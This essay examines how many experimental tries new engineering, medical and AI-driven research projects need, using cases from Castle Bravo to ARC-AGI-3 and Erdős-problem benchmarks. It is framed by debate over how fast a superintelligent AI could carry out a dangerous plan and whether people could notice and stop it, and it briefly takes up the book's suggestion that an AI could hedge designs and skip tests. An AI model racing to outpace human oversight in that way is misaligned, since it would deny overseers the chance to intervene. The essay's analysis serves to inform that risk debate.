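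Experiments can run in parallel when none of them depends on the result of another. The four experiments on ten variables can, because the table fixes them in advance. *Design of Experiment* describes a way to choose all three weighings beforehand too, so a biologist with three identical sets of twelve samples could run the equivalent tests at the same time. In other cases, working in parallel takes more tests, because the experimenter can't use early results to skip later ones. A player would have to fire at 63 squares at once to find the submarine in one round.

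How far anyone can speed up a single test depends on what it has to wait for:

| What the test waits for | Typical pace | Ways to speed it up | What may go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wear on a bridge | A century of traffic | A machine can apply 36.5 million loads, or 1,000 lorries a day for 100 years, in about six weeks | Rust may not keep pace with the loading |
| A medicine going stale | Two or three years on the shelf | Storing it warmer, since many reactions go about twice as fast for every 10 °C | Heat may start reactions that would not happen at room temperature |
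| Growing cells | About a day per division for many human cells, 20 minutes for some bacteria | Using faster-growing cells | Bacteria differ from human cells in many ways |
| Crops | Often one harvest a year | Artificial light, which allows up to six generations of wheat a year | A glasshouse doesn't reproduce real winters, pests and droughts |
| Patients | Five years to measure five-year survival | Measuring an earlier sign, such as blood pressure | The sign may improve while the patients do not |

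Each shortcut works only if the quick test predicts the result of the slow one. In the 1980s doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because these often came before sudden death. Doctors could see within days whether a drug suppressed the irregular heartbeats, but it took years to learn whether it prevented deaths. When researchers ran the slow trial, patients on two of the drugs died more than twice as often as those on a placebo. Someone who understood the heart better might have predicted this, but no number of repetitions of the quick test could have revealed it.

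One commenter on Ruthenis's essay said the remaining disagreement was whether a superintelligence would compress 500 years of research into 5 weeks or into 50 years, and thought the end result would be the same either way. But the difference matters to anyone who hopes to notice a dangerous project and stop it. In five weeks, many human cells could divide about 35 times, but a field of wheat could not grow from seed to harvest, and a one-year trial could not finish. A plan could keep to that schedule only if its tests were quick or earlier researchers had already done the slow ones.

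## What first attempts in engineering and medicine show

Engineers sometimes have to make a first full attempt without a rehearsal because the machine is too scarce or expensive to test whole, or has to work on another planet. Some of these attempts have succeeded, and those that failed often did so because of something nobody had tested.

### Three that worked

The United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 without first running a full test. The Los Alamos laboratory had only enough enriched uranium for one bomb. In this design, a gun fires one piece of uranium into another, so that together they are large enough for a chain reaction. The physicists had fired the gun many times with ordinary uranium, which can't explode, and had measured how close smaller pieces of enriched uranium came to a chain reaction. Less than 2 per cent of the bomb's uranium split, but the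 bomb exploded with the force of about 15,000 tons of TNT.

They had also planned a gun-type plutonium bomb. In 1944 they measured the first plutonium from a reactor and found that it split spontaneously far more often than earlier samples, so the bomb would have blown itself apart too early. They switched to a more complicated design, which they did not trust without a full test, and tested it in New Mexico three weeks before Hiroshima.

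NASA landed both of its Viking probes on Mars in 1976. The Soviet Union had already tried to land four probes there, but only one had reached the surface intact, and it stopped transmitting within two minutes. Earlier spacecraft had measured the Martian atmosphere, and NASA had tested the parachute at supersonic speed high above New Mexico, where the air is about as thin. Pictures from orbit showed that the first landing site was too rough, so NASA spent two more weeks looking for a smoother one. Even so, Viking 1 landed about 8 metres from a boulder large enough to wreck it.

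The James Webb Space Telescope had to unfold itself in space after its launch in December 2021, too far away for anyone to repair it. NASA counted 344 places where a single failure could have ended the mission. If each had worked with a probability of 99.9 per cent, independently of the others, the chance that all of them worked would have been:

0.999^344 ≈ 0.71

At 99.99 per cent reliability each, the chance of success rises to 97 per cent. To reach that reliability, engineers repeatedly unfolded the telescope's sunshield on the ground. It tore in one test, and screws came loose when engineers shook the spacecraft to simulate a launch. The telescope unfolded correctly on its first try in space, but only after years of trial and error on Earth.

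### Three that failed

Europe's Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight in June 1996. Its navigation unit reused Ariane 4 software that stored a number related to the rocket's sideways speed in a format that could not hold anything above 32,767. Ariane 5 gained sideways speed about five times faster than Ariane 4, so the number exceeded that limit and the unit shut down. The backup ran the same software and had already failed the same way. Engineers had tested the unit for Ariane 4 but had not run it through a simulated Ariane 5 flight. The official inquiry concluded that such a simulation would have exposed the fault.

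NASA lost contact with Mars Polar Lander in December 1999. The most likely explanation is that the software mistook a jolt from the unfolding legs for a landing and switched off the engines about 40 metres above the ground. Tests had shown that the legs could produce a false landing signal. The team had tested the landing sequence with incorrectly wired sensors and did not repeat the whole test after correcting the wiring. Steven Adler notes in his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that engineers can only approximate the conditions of a Mars landing beforehand, but they can pay for another try. In 2008 NASA landed Phoenix, a probe of similar design.

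SpaceX had fired the engines of its first rocket, Falcon 1, on the ground, but the rocket failed three times before it reached orbit:

- In 2006 a corroded nut let fuel leak, and the engine caught fire.
- In 2007 liquid oxygen sloshed in the second stage and sent it out of control. The engineers had considered sloshing but judged the risk too small to justify adding baffles.
- In August 2008 a new engine kept pushing slightly after it shut down, so the first stage ran into the second. The leftover pressure in the engine was lower than normal air pressure, so ground tests had not revealed the push.

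The engineers lengthened the pause before the stages separated, and the fourth rocket reached orbit eight weeks later.

These failures offer some support for the idea that a capable reasoner could succeed on the first try. Without a new experiment, a more careful reasoner could have found the Ariane 5 fault by comparing the old software with the new flight path, and could have calculated the leftover thrust in Falcon 1's engine. Finding the corroded nut would have required someone to inspect the rocket. But each fault is easy to see now because investigators have identified it. Before each flight, the reasoner would have had to check thousands of assumptions without knowing which was wrong.

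### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a new hydrogen bomb design at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, scientists predicted that the test, called Castle Bravo, would produce 6 to 7 megatons (millions of tons of TNT), but it produced 15.

The usual explanation is that the designers overlooked a reaction. About 40 per cent of the lithium in the fuel was lithium-6, and the rest was lithium-7. Lithium-6 produces tritium when a neutron hits it, and tritium is a form of hydrogen that fuses readily and releases a great deal of energy. The designers supposedly assumed that lithium-7 would add almost nothing to the yield, although fast neutrons can produce tritium from it too. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) discusses Bravo as an example of an incomplete model. It gives lithium-7 as the cause of both this result and that of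 a later test, Castle Romeo, which produced three times the predicted yield.

This explanation is probably false, so Bravo may not be a perfect example of leading physicists misled by one wrong assumption. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, confirm that Los Alamos knew little about the reaction at the time. Its estimate of how readily lithium-7 produces tritium rose more than sixfold between March and July 1954. But when Los Alamos scientists recalculated the explosion with modern programs, lithium-7 contributed little to the calculated yield, and the Livermore laboratory got similar results with its own programs. Bates and Chadwick did not publish the detailed calculations, so outsiders can't check them. They suspect that the original forecast may have misjudged how materials behave under extreme pressure, but they say the real reason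 may never be fully understood.

The physicists were therefore wrong by a factor of more than two, and seventy years later physicists still can't say which assumption was wrong. This is an extreme form of Duhem's problem, because the explosion tested all the assumptions at once.

The error in the yield did less harm than people often suppose. *CASTLE BRAVO* (2013), a history from a US Defense Department information centre, reports that the designers had also calculated an upper limit, and that the actual yield of 15 megatons was within it. The planners protected equipment against the most probable yield but people against the highest possible one. William Ogle, who commanded the scientific group, kept aircraft far enough away to withstand an explosion even larger than 15 megatons, which may have saved their crews.

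The planners had no such margin for radioactive fallout. It reached the inhabited atoll of Rongelap, 125 miles away, and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. According to the same history, the islands would have been contaminated even at the predicted yield, because a 7-megaton explosion later in the series produced a cloud of similar size. The wind at the important heights blew within about 10 degrees of the forecast, although officials claimed it had changed unexpectedly.

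The planners could have learned about the danger from a full-scale, 10-megaton test in 1952. But *Castle Bravo revisited* (Wellerstein, 2013) explains that the fallout from that test blew out over the open sea, while the monitoring seems to have covered only islands. Many officials concluded that there had been very little fallout.

### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

The physicists made a more frightening prediction correctly. During the wartime bomb project, Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might make the nitrogen in the air fuse and set off a reaction that would spread through the whole atmosphere. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* recounts that he took the problem to Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical division. Bethe concluded that it could not happen. In 1946, after the first explosions, Teller and two colleagues wrote up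 a fuller version of the argument:

1. They supposed that something had already heated a region of air enough for its nitrogen to fuse.
2. They calculated how much energy the reactions would release, deliberately choosing assumptions that exaggerated it. For example, they assumed that all the energy stayed where the reactions produced it.
3. They calculated how much energy the hot electrons would lose as radiation, which escapes easily because air is transparent to it.
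4. They compared the two, and the losses were always greater.

The margin was smallest at around 100 billion degrees, where energy losses were still about 1.6 times the gains. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their conclusion that heating the air that much would take a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres. Even then, collisions between electrons and light would drain more energy and stop the reaction.

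Whether the atmosphere would burn was an easier kind of question than the yield of Bravo. The physicists could rule out a burning atmosphere by showing that one quantity was larger than another, while assuming the more dangerous value wherever they were uncertain, whereas forecasting a yield required them to get every important quantity nearly right.

The argument could still have contained a mistake. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, from whom *The Black Hole Case* takes the example of Bravo, point out that a calculated risk must include the chance that the calculation is flawed:

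P(disaster) = P(sound) × P(disaster | sound) + P(flawed) × P(disaster | flawed)

Suppose a calculation gives a one-in-a-billion risk of disaster, but one such calculation in a thousand is flawed, and the chance of disaster is 1 per cent when the calculation is flawed. The total risk is then about one in 100,000. Inside Science cites a 1959 article in which the physicist Arthur Compton recalled that he would have stopped the project if the risk to the Earth had been more than about three in a million. The total risk in this example would exceed that limit, however small the calculated risk was. The survival of the atmosphere is also weak evidence of how reliable such calculations are, because nobody would be alive to record a failure.

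### How often first attempts work

Famous cases don't show how often first attempts succeed. Computer chips and medicines provide better figures, because people have counted large numbers of them.

Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) asked engineers whether the first manufactured version of their latest chip was good enough to go into production. Only 5 per cent said yes, down from 14.4 per cent in 2024. The 2022 survey found 24 per cent, but Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* warns against comparing exact figures from before 2024 with later ones, because the survey changed how it recruited participants that year.

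The 5 per cent also comes from a fairly small group. Siemens EDA's summary counts 320 participants who worked on this type of chip, so the figure represents about 16 people. Many participants worked on processors and AI chips, which are among the most complicated. Siemens also sells software for finding design errors, so it benefits when companies worry about them. Still, even if the success rate were several times higher, most new chips would need another version.

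For medicines, an analysis by the American trade group BIO and its partners followed drugs in human trials from 2011 to 2020. It found that 52 per cent passed the first phase, which mainly tests safety. Of those, 28.9 per cent passed the second phase, which looks for signs that the drug works, and 57.8 per cent of the remainder passed the larger third phase. Regulators approved 90.6 per cent of the drugs that companies then submitted. The chance of getting through all four stages was:

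0.520 × 0.289 × 0.578 × 0.906 ≈ 0.079

About one drug in 13 therefore succeeded, after companies had already discarded many more in laboratory and animal tests.

Ordinary road bridges do much better, for reasons that the comparison makes clear:

| First attempt | Share that succeed | Quality of the models | Tests of parts | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary road bridge | Nearly all | Good for familiar materials and loads | Steel, concrete and soil | Large, because engineers can add strength cheaply |
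| New computer chip | About 5 per cent in the 2026 survey | Very good for each part, but there are too many combinations to check | Simulations of each block and of the whole chip | Almost none against a mistake in the logic |
| New drug entering human trials | About 8 per cent | Often poor for human disease | Cells and animals | Limited, because a higher dose may do harm |

Chip designers know exactly how each switch should behave, but they can't test every state of a chip, because even 300 one-bit memory cells have more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* describes how a finished chip can fail when hardware, software and power supply interact, even if every block passed its own tests. The standard is also strict, since one serious error among billions of correct parts counts as a failure.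 Engineers can usually fix the error in the next version, but Siemens EDA's *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* (2025) reports that a new set of manufacturing masks for the most advanced chips costs tens of millions of dollars.

Drug developers often fail because they misunderstand the disease. Of the drugs that failed in phase 2 or 3 trials between 2013 and 2015, about half did not work well enough and about a quarter were unsafe. Better evidence improves the odds of success. Eric Minikel and colleagues (2024) found that a drug was 2.6 times as likely to succeed if human genetic data had already linked its target to the disease.

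A safety margin doesn't help if the tests used to set it can't reveal the danger. In 2006 doctors in London gave six healthy men an experimental antibody, TGN1412, at one five-hundredth of a dose that had not harmed monkeys. All six became critically ill but survived. Researchers later found that some of the monkeys' immune cells lacked the molecule that the antibody acted on in humans, so the animal tests could not have revealed the danger.

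Bridge builders make similar mistakes with unfamiliar designs. London's Millennium Bridge, an unusually slender footbridge, opened in June 2000 and closed two days later because it swayed. It was easily strong enough, but its designers had not allowed for how people adjust their steps when a deck moves sideways, which increases the movement. Japanese engineers had described this effect in 1993. The designers added dampers, and the bridge reopened in 2002.

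### Sokolsky's thirty years

In *Contra EY*, Sokolsky estimates how long a superhuman AI would need to develop a radically new technology. He looks at inventions that had little to build on and excludes quick projects that drew on decades of earlier work, such as an American jet fighter that took 143 days. He concludes that the AI would need at least 30 years, however intelligent it was, because it would depend on humans to carry out its experiments.

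His figures depend heavily on when he starts and stops the clock:

| Technology | What Sokolsky counts | Years | What the figure hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | The Wright brothers' first work to mass production | 27 | The first successful prototype took 4 years, and factories built well over 100,000 aircraft during the First World War |
| Submarine | A working prototype to one that could sink a warship | 63 | Few people worked on submarines for much of that time |
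| Atomic bomb | Einstein's theory of relativity to Hiroshima | 40 | Less than 7 years passed between the discovery of nuclear fission and the bomb |
| mRNA vaccine | The first synthetic mRNA to a mass-produced vaccine | 36 | The Covid vaccines took less than a year from the virus's genetic sequence to approval for emergency use |
| LED lighting | An experimental light to a useful lamp | 30 | White lamps had to wait for better crystals for blue LEDs |
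| Digital photography | Its invention to beating film on cost and quality | 30 | Kodak had a working camera in 1975 |

Moderna's Covid vaccine shows how much the starting point matters. He lists it among the quick projects, at 45 days from the virus's sequence to the first batch, but lists mRNA vaccines among the slow ones, at 36 years. Moderna settled on its design within two days of seeing the sequence, and that first design was 94 per cent effective in a large trial. The company could work so quickly because other researchers had spent years learning how to make mRNA safe to inject and how to stabilise a similar virus's protein.

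Commenters on the essay object that some inventions took a long time because few people were trying, and others because nobody had the right materials. Commenters also argue that an AI could work on one problem without interruption and would start with far more data than the inventors on the list. One commenter agrees that an AI would need a lot of trial and error but doubts that each trial would take it as long as it takes people.

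These objections undermine the 30-year figure, but they don't show that the time would be short. A commenter whom Sokolsky quotes points out that even a factory with the right machines takes 14 to 24 weeks to turn raw materials into finished chips. If a new chip needed three versions, manufacturing alone would take 42 to 72 weeks.

Sokolsky also chose his inventions after he knew how long they had taken. Someone who wanted a shorter time could choose X-rays, which doctors were using to examine broken bones within three months of Wilhelm Röntgen's discovery in 1895. Lists of famous first attempts have the same weakness, because people remember a moon rocket or a disaster and forget thousands of ordinary bridges. Moderna's mRNA vaccine worked well, but another mRNA vaccine, from the German company CureVac, was only 48 per cent effective in its main trial. A safer way to estimate the odds for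 a new project is to choose a group of similar projects before looking at how they turned out, and then count every one, including the abandoned ones.

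## How many tries AI systems need in research

Some tests of AI systems count every attempt, because the researchers fix the tasks in advance and report failures as well as successes. But a try can be one molecule, a round of laboratory work with thousands of reactions, three days of work on a proof, or a single move in a game. A low number of tries in one field is therefore weak evidence about how many a system would need in another.

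### Antibodies and medicines

Antibodies are proteins that bind to a particular target, such as a molecule on the surface of a virus, and many modern medicines consist of them. Developers usually find a new one by immunising an animal or by screening a huge number of candidates. In 2025 the American start-up Chai Discovery tested whether its AI model Chai-2 could design them from scratch:

1. The company picked 52 targets, none of which had a known antibody structure in the Protein Data Bank.
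2. It gave Chai-2 each target and the spot on it where the antibody should bind.
3. Chai-2 designed up to 20 candidates per target. Some were nanobodies, which are smaller relatives of antibodies.
4. A laboratory made the candidates and measured whether they bound. The work took less than two weeks from design to result.

The Chai Discovery team (2025), in *Zero-shot antibody design in a 24-well plate*, reports a hit rate of 16 per cent, so about one antibody design in six bound its target when first tested in the laboratory. Chai Discovery's press release puts the hit rate of earlier methods below 0.1 per cent. At that rate, a developer would need more than 1,000 designs, on average, to get one that binds.

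The average hides a large difference between targets. If every design had the same 16 per cent chance, the chance of at least one hit among 20 designs would be:

1 − 0.84^20 ≈ 0.97

Nearly every target should then have produced a hit, but only about half did. The hit rate was therefore roughly 32 per cent on those targets and zero on the rest. Someone with a single target can't tell from the average which group it is in, and ordering another 20 designs may not help if the target is a hard one.

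In November 2025 a rival company, Nabla Bio, reported that its JAM-2 model had found binders for all 16 targets it tried, with average hit rates of 39 per cent for one antibody format and 18 per cent for another. Each company tested its own product on targets it chose, so the two sets of figures may not be comparable. Binding is also only an early step towards a medicine, which must be safe and improve the patient's disease.

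AI-designed drugs have a much shorter record in patients. Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, counted the drugs from AI-focused companies that had finished a phase of testing by the end of 2023. In phase 1, which tests safety, 21 of 24 succeeded, compared with about half of all drugs. In phase 2, which tests for signs of benefit, 4 of 10 succeeded, compared with 28.9 per cent of all drugs. A group of ten ordinary drugs would do at least that well about a third of the time. AI may therefore be better at designing safe molecules than at choosing which biological process to target, but ten drugs are too few to tell.

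A later trial of rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, was more encouraging. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose both the drug's target and the molecule. In the 12-week trial of 71 patients, published in 2025, the amount of air that patients on the highest dose could breathe out rose by 98 millilitres on average, while it fell by 20 millilitres in those on a placebo. Each group had only about 18 patients, so a larger trial will have to confirm the benefit.

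### Laboratories that work in rounds

When a batch of designs fails, an AI system can study the results and design another. *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026) followed this process through three rounds. Aptamers are short strands of DNA or RNA that fold up and bind to a target, much as antibodies do. AI agents designed them for two proteins, myoglobin from muscle and thrombin from blood, and a laboratory tested every round:

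| Round | Designs that bound to myoglobin | Designs that bound to thrombin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 of 196 (10.2%) | 0 of 167 |
| 2 | 9 of 244 (3.7%) | 54 of 208 (26.0%) |
| 3 | 184 of 549 (33.5%) | 131 of 311 (42.1%) |

The researchers also included random strands in every round, and none of them bound.

All 167 of the first designs for thrombin failed because the part of each strand meant to bind to the protein stuck to the strand's own primers, the standard end pieces that a laboratory uses to copy DNA. The rules for how DNA strands pair up are well known, so a more careful reasoner might have avoided this without an experiment. The dip for myoglobin in round 2 happened because an extra test removed strands that were sticking to the laboratory's materials rather than to the protein. The agents had therefore been learning partly from false successes.

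The researchers then tested whether software could have replaced the laboratory. They used 12 computer-generated scores to try to pick out the binders among the round 3 strands, without any laboratory results. The agents that had learned from the earlier rounds did better. This is good evidence that the experiments supplied information the existing software lacked, though a future program might need fewer experiments.

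OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks ran a much larger project on cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of ingredients taken from cells instead of in living cells. OpenAI's model GPT-5 proposed mixtures, robots prepared and measured them, and GPT-5 used the results to propose more. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers protein synthesis cost* reports that the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures in six rounds. The best result cut the cost of a gram of protein by 40 per cent from the previous record. The companies' paper, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, also reports that the amount of protein per litre rose by 27 per cent.

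GPT-5 beat the record three rounds after OpenAI gave it a computer, a web browser and the relevant scientific papers. That fits the idea that results from past experiments can replace new ones, although GPT-5 may also have learned from its own earlier rounds.

The project needed few rounds but ran about 6,000 tests in each. According to R&D World, the work took six months, or about a month per round, and cut the cost of one protein that laboratories often use for comparisons to $422 a gram. That protein glows green, so a machine can measure how much of it a mixture has made by shining a light on it. A project with slower or more expensive tests could not copy this approach, however good the model was at proposing mixtures.

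### Mathematics

Mathematicians don't need a laboratory, but they still try ideas that fail. In February 2026 eleven of them set AI systems ten problems from their own unpublished work, a challenge they called First Proof. eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 'Impossible' Math Problems* reports that publicly available models solved two. OpenAI tried all ten with an internal model and at first claimed to have solved six, then withdrew one claim. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), it is hard to establish whether such proofs are correct without expert review.

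A proof written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, avoids most of this difficulty because a computer can check every step. The research group Epoch AI used Lean to test AI models on problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who keeps a catalogue of these problems, chose 68 that he considered especially interesting and difficult. All were unsolved in August 2026. Each model got one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours.

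In Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, at a cost of $218 and $247, and the other four models tested solved none. The test may underestimate how often a model can find a proof, because translating a proof into Lean can take an enormous amount of work. When an OpenAI model solved another of Erdős's problems, the ordinary proof was 18 pages long and the Lean version was 1.2 million lines.

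An attempt in this test is also very different from a first try at building a bridge, because the model can write a proof, learn from Lean that a step is wrong, and revise it repeatedly until it runs out of money or time. With Lean, each of these failures costs little and does no harm. The test therefore measures how often a few days of trial and error succeed, but not how often the first idea was right.

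Epoch AI also made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different set-ups. These don't count towards its score, but they show how much the outcome varied from one attempt to the next:

| Problem number | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
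| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Another 172 attempts at the other problems all failed. Repetition helped with three problems that Astra could solve only some of the time, but most problems on the list remained unsolved. It also made the solutions far more expensive. No successful attempt cost more than $1,384, but Epoch AI spent over $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 for each of the five problems solved.

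On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, arranged in 372 groups of related results. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that the average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. These figures don't give a success rate, because one group may settle several problems and OpenAI published only the results it considered significant.

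OpenAI gave even less information about ten earlier results from Astra. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems without success, but according to eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, it has not disclosed how many.

OpenAI warned that any of the 722 manuscripts that lacked a formal check might contain errors. It withdrew three manuscripts less than 24 hours after publishing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two related ones. OpenAI also revised 14 others, in some cases to correct citations. These 17 are about 2 per cent of the manuscripts, but mathematicians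 may take years to check the rest.

Many of the results do have Lean proofs. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of its 68 problems as solved, many of them by OpenAI's October release. Astra had failed to solve 12 of the 17 in any of Epoch AI's attempts.

### Learning an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, measures how many actions a system needs to learn something new. It consists of simple, turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The player has to press buttons to find out what they do, work out the aim, and then achieve it. The score compares the number of actions the system took with the number people needed, so a system that solves a game through many random button presses scores very low.

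People can solve every game in the test. When the foundation released it in March 2026, every leading AI model scored below 1 per cent. Scores then rose very quickly:

| Model | Date | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | Standard | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | By July 2026 | Standard | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | Standard | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Standard | 62.7% |
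| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

The GPT-5.5 figure comes from The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, the Opus 5 figure from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and the Astra figures from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

A harness is the software that connects a model to the games, and it greatly affects the model's score. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to write. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the source of the 7.8 per cent in the table, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol lost its private reasoning after every action under this harness, so it had to work out the game afresh each time. It also lost its oldest actions once the record grew too long. When OpenAI let the model keep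 its reasoning and summarise long records, its score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, because much of what had looked like slow learning was forgetting.

The Provider Adapter harness gives a model the same kind of help. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises the many reports, including TNW's own, that compared Astra's 99.9 per cent on this harness with Sol's 7.8 per cent on the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the Standard harness, still eight times Sol's score. Both comparisons are useful if kept separate. The Standard scores show how much the models improved under equal conditions, and the Provider Adapter score shows what Astra can do with a good memory.

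With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of the levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to keep needing more exploration than people even after they could solve the games. In a separate test that let Astra run its own programs, it wrote a small model of a maze with moving guards and checked the model's predictions against the game. It could then plan with the model instead of using up actions.

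Astra still had to explore, because a game's opening screen doesn't reveal all of its rules. The games are also much simpler than most of the world. ARC Prize notes that they have fixed rules and definite goals, and that the same action in the same situation always has the same result. In biology, repeating an experiment can give a different result.

### Whether the number of tries could fall to zero

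In some kinds of research, AI systems clearly need fewer tries than they used to. The largest measured drop is in antibody design, where Chai-2 needs less than a hundredth as many designs per hit as earlier methods, according to its makers. In unfamiliar games, Astra needs about half as many actions as a person. But the protein synthesis project took thousands of tests per round, and phase 2 trial results do not yet show that AI-designed drugs fail less often. Progress has been fastest where AI systems can learn from large archives, as AlphaFold did, or where a computer can easily check an answer.

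People who believe in first-try success can argue that the number of tries needed will keep falling. Many failures that looked unavoidable turned out to be faults in a particular system. Within two months of Epoch AI's test, others had solved twelve problems on which Astra had always failed, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score nearly tripled once it could retain its own reasoning. On this view, most of the remaining failures also come from poor reasoning, and better systems will remove them.

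Sceptics can answer that some tries supply facts that no reasoning could. An aptamer may bind to something in the laboratory that nobody thought to include in the calculation, and half of Chai-2's targets produced no hit. As systems improve, the avoidable failures disappear first, so the number of tries could fall quickly for years and then level off at the number needed to learn the missing facts.

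The trend can't settle this, because both views predict nearly the same figures until late in the process. Suppose a kind of project takes 1,000 failures before the first success. In one possible future, the number of failures falls tenfold every year. In the other, three failures are unavoidable and only the rest fall tenfold:

| Year | Failures if all are avoidable | Failures if three are unavoidable |
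|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 100 | 103 |
| 2 | 10 | 13 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 3.1 |

After two years of measurements, the number has fallen by about 99 per cent in both cases. Real results vary between projects by far more than the difference between 10 and 13, so nobody could tell which case would occur.

A perfect record wouldn't prove the limit is zero either. Astra solved problem 74 in all six attempts, but a system that succeeded only 61 per cent of the time would still have about a 5 per cent chance of doing that. A long run of failures is also inconclusive because it may be due only to the limitations of the system that was trying, as the twelve problems show.

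There is also no reason to expect one limit for all projects. The number of tests needed depends on what earlier records contain, as in the puzzle of the twelve balls, and an average over many projects doesn't show these differences.

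## How a plan can succeed although its author errs

The number of tries a project needs may never fall to zero, but a plan can succeed despite its author's mistakes if it leaves room for them. The author can often work out beforehand how much error the plan can tolerate.

### Steps and attempts

Suppose a plan has 50 steps, each with a 99 per cent chance of working. If a single failure ruins the plan and the steps fail independently of one another, the chance of success is:

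0.99^50 ≈ 0.605

An author who is right 99 times out of 100 therefore fails about two times in five. Now suppose she can check each step and, if it has failed, undo it and try once more. A step then ruins the plan only if it fails twice, which has a chance of 1 in 10,000:

0.9999^50 ≈ 0.995

She is still just as likely to err at each step, but most of her errors now only delay her a little. She does need to notice them. If she misses one failure in ten, her chance of success falls to about 95 per cent.

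Other plans need only one success. An inventor with 100 different designs for a pump, each with a 5 per cent chance of working, has an excellent chance of ending up with a pump:

1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 0.994

This also assumes that the designs fail independently. If they share a mistake, most of the advantage disappears, even though each design still has a 5 per cent chance on average:

| How the 100 designs are related | Chance that at least one works |
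|---|---|
| Independent, with a 5 per cent chance each | 99.4% |
| All rely on an assumption with a 50 per cent chance of being true; if it is true, each has an independent 10 per cent chance | 50% |
| All rely on an assumption with a 5 per cent chance of being true; if it is true, they all work | 5% |

Ariane 5's backup navigation unit failed along with the main one because both ran the same software, and Chai-2's antibody designs for any one target tended to succeed or fail together. A hundred copies of one AI system may similarly amount to far fewer than a hundred independent attempts, because they learned from the same data and are likely to make the same mistakes.

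### Margins and hedges

A safety margin lets a plan succeed even when the author's numbers are wrong. Suppose an engineer expects the heaviest load on a small bridge to be 100 tonnes. Her estimates of the load and of the bridge's strength each have a standard deviation of 10 per cent, and the errors follow a bell curve. If she designs the bridge to carry 100 tonnes, it has an even chance of failing. She can reduce that risk by paying for more steel, without improving her estimates. Designing for 150 tonnes lowers the chance of failure to about 1 in 360, and designing for 200 tonnes lowers it to about 1 in 250,000.

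But a safety margin helps only against the kinds of error the planner has thought of. Extra strength did not stop the Millennium Bridge from swaying, and the planners of Castle Bravo allowed for a larger explosion but not for the fallout.

When several theories remain possible, a planner can sometimes build something that works under all of them. *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that an AI could take its ten best guesses, design a device that works whichever one is right, and skip the tests. Its example is the GPS satellites, which supposedly had two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory and one that didn't.

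A test satellite launched in 1977 used one atomic clock and carried a device that could apply Einstein's correction to it. Engineers left the correction off for about 20 days, found that the clock ran fast by an amount within 1 per cent of the prediction, and then switched it on. Their design would have worked whether Einstein was right or wrong, but they still ran the test. This kind of hedge fails if the truth is not among the possibilities the design allows for.

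### Correction during the attempt

A spacecraft doesn't have to leave the Earth on exactly the right course. Suppose it sets out on a three-day trip to the Moon with an error of 1 metre per second in its sideways speed. If we ignore gravity, it would miss its target by about 260 kilometres. Halfway there, navigators measure its path and correct its course, leaving an error of 0.1 metres per second. It would now miss by 13 kilometres. A second correction, equally accurate and made six hours before arrival, reduces the miss to about 2 kilometres.

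NASA planned up to four course corrections for Apollo 11's outward journey, and the crew needed only one. The landing was still a first try, because the corrections were part of the attempt. Someone who claims a reasoner could succeed on the first try may therefore mean only that it could keep its errors small enough to correct along the way.

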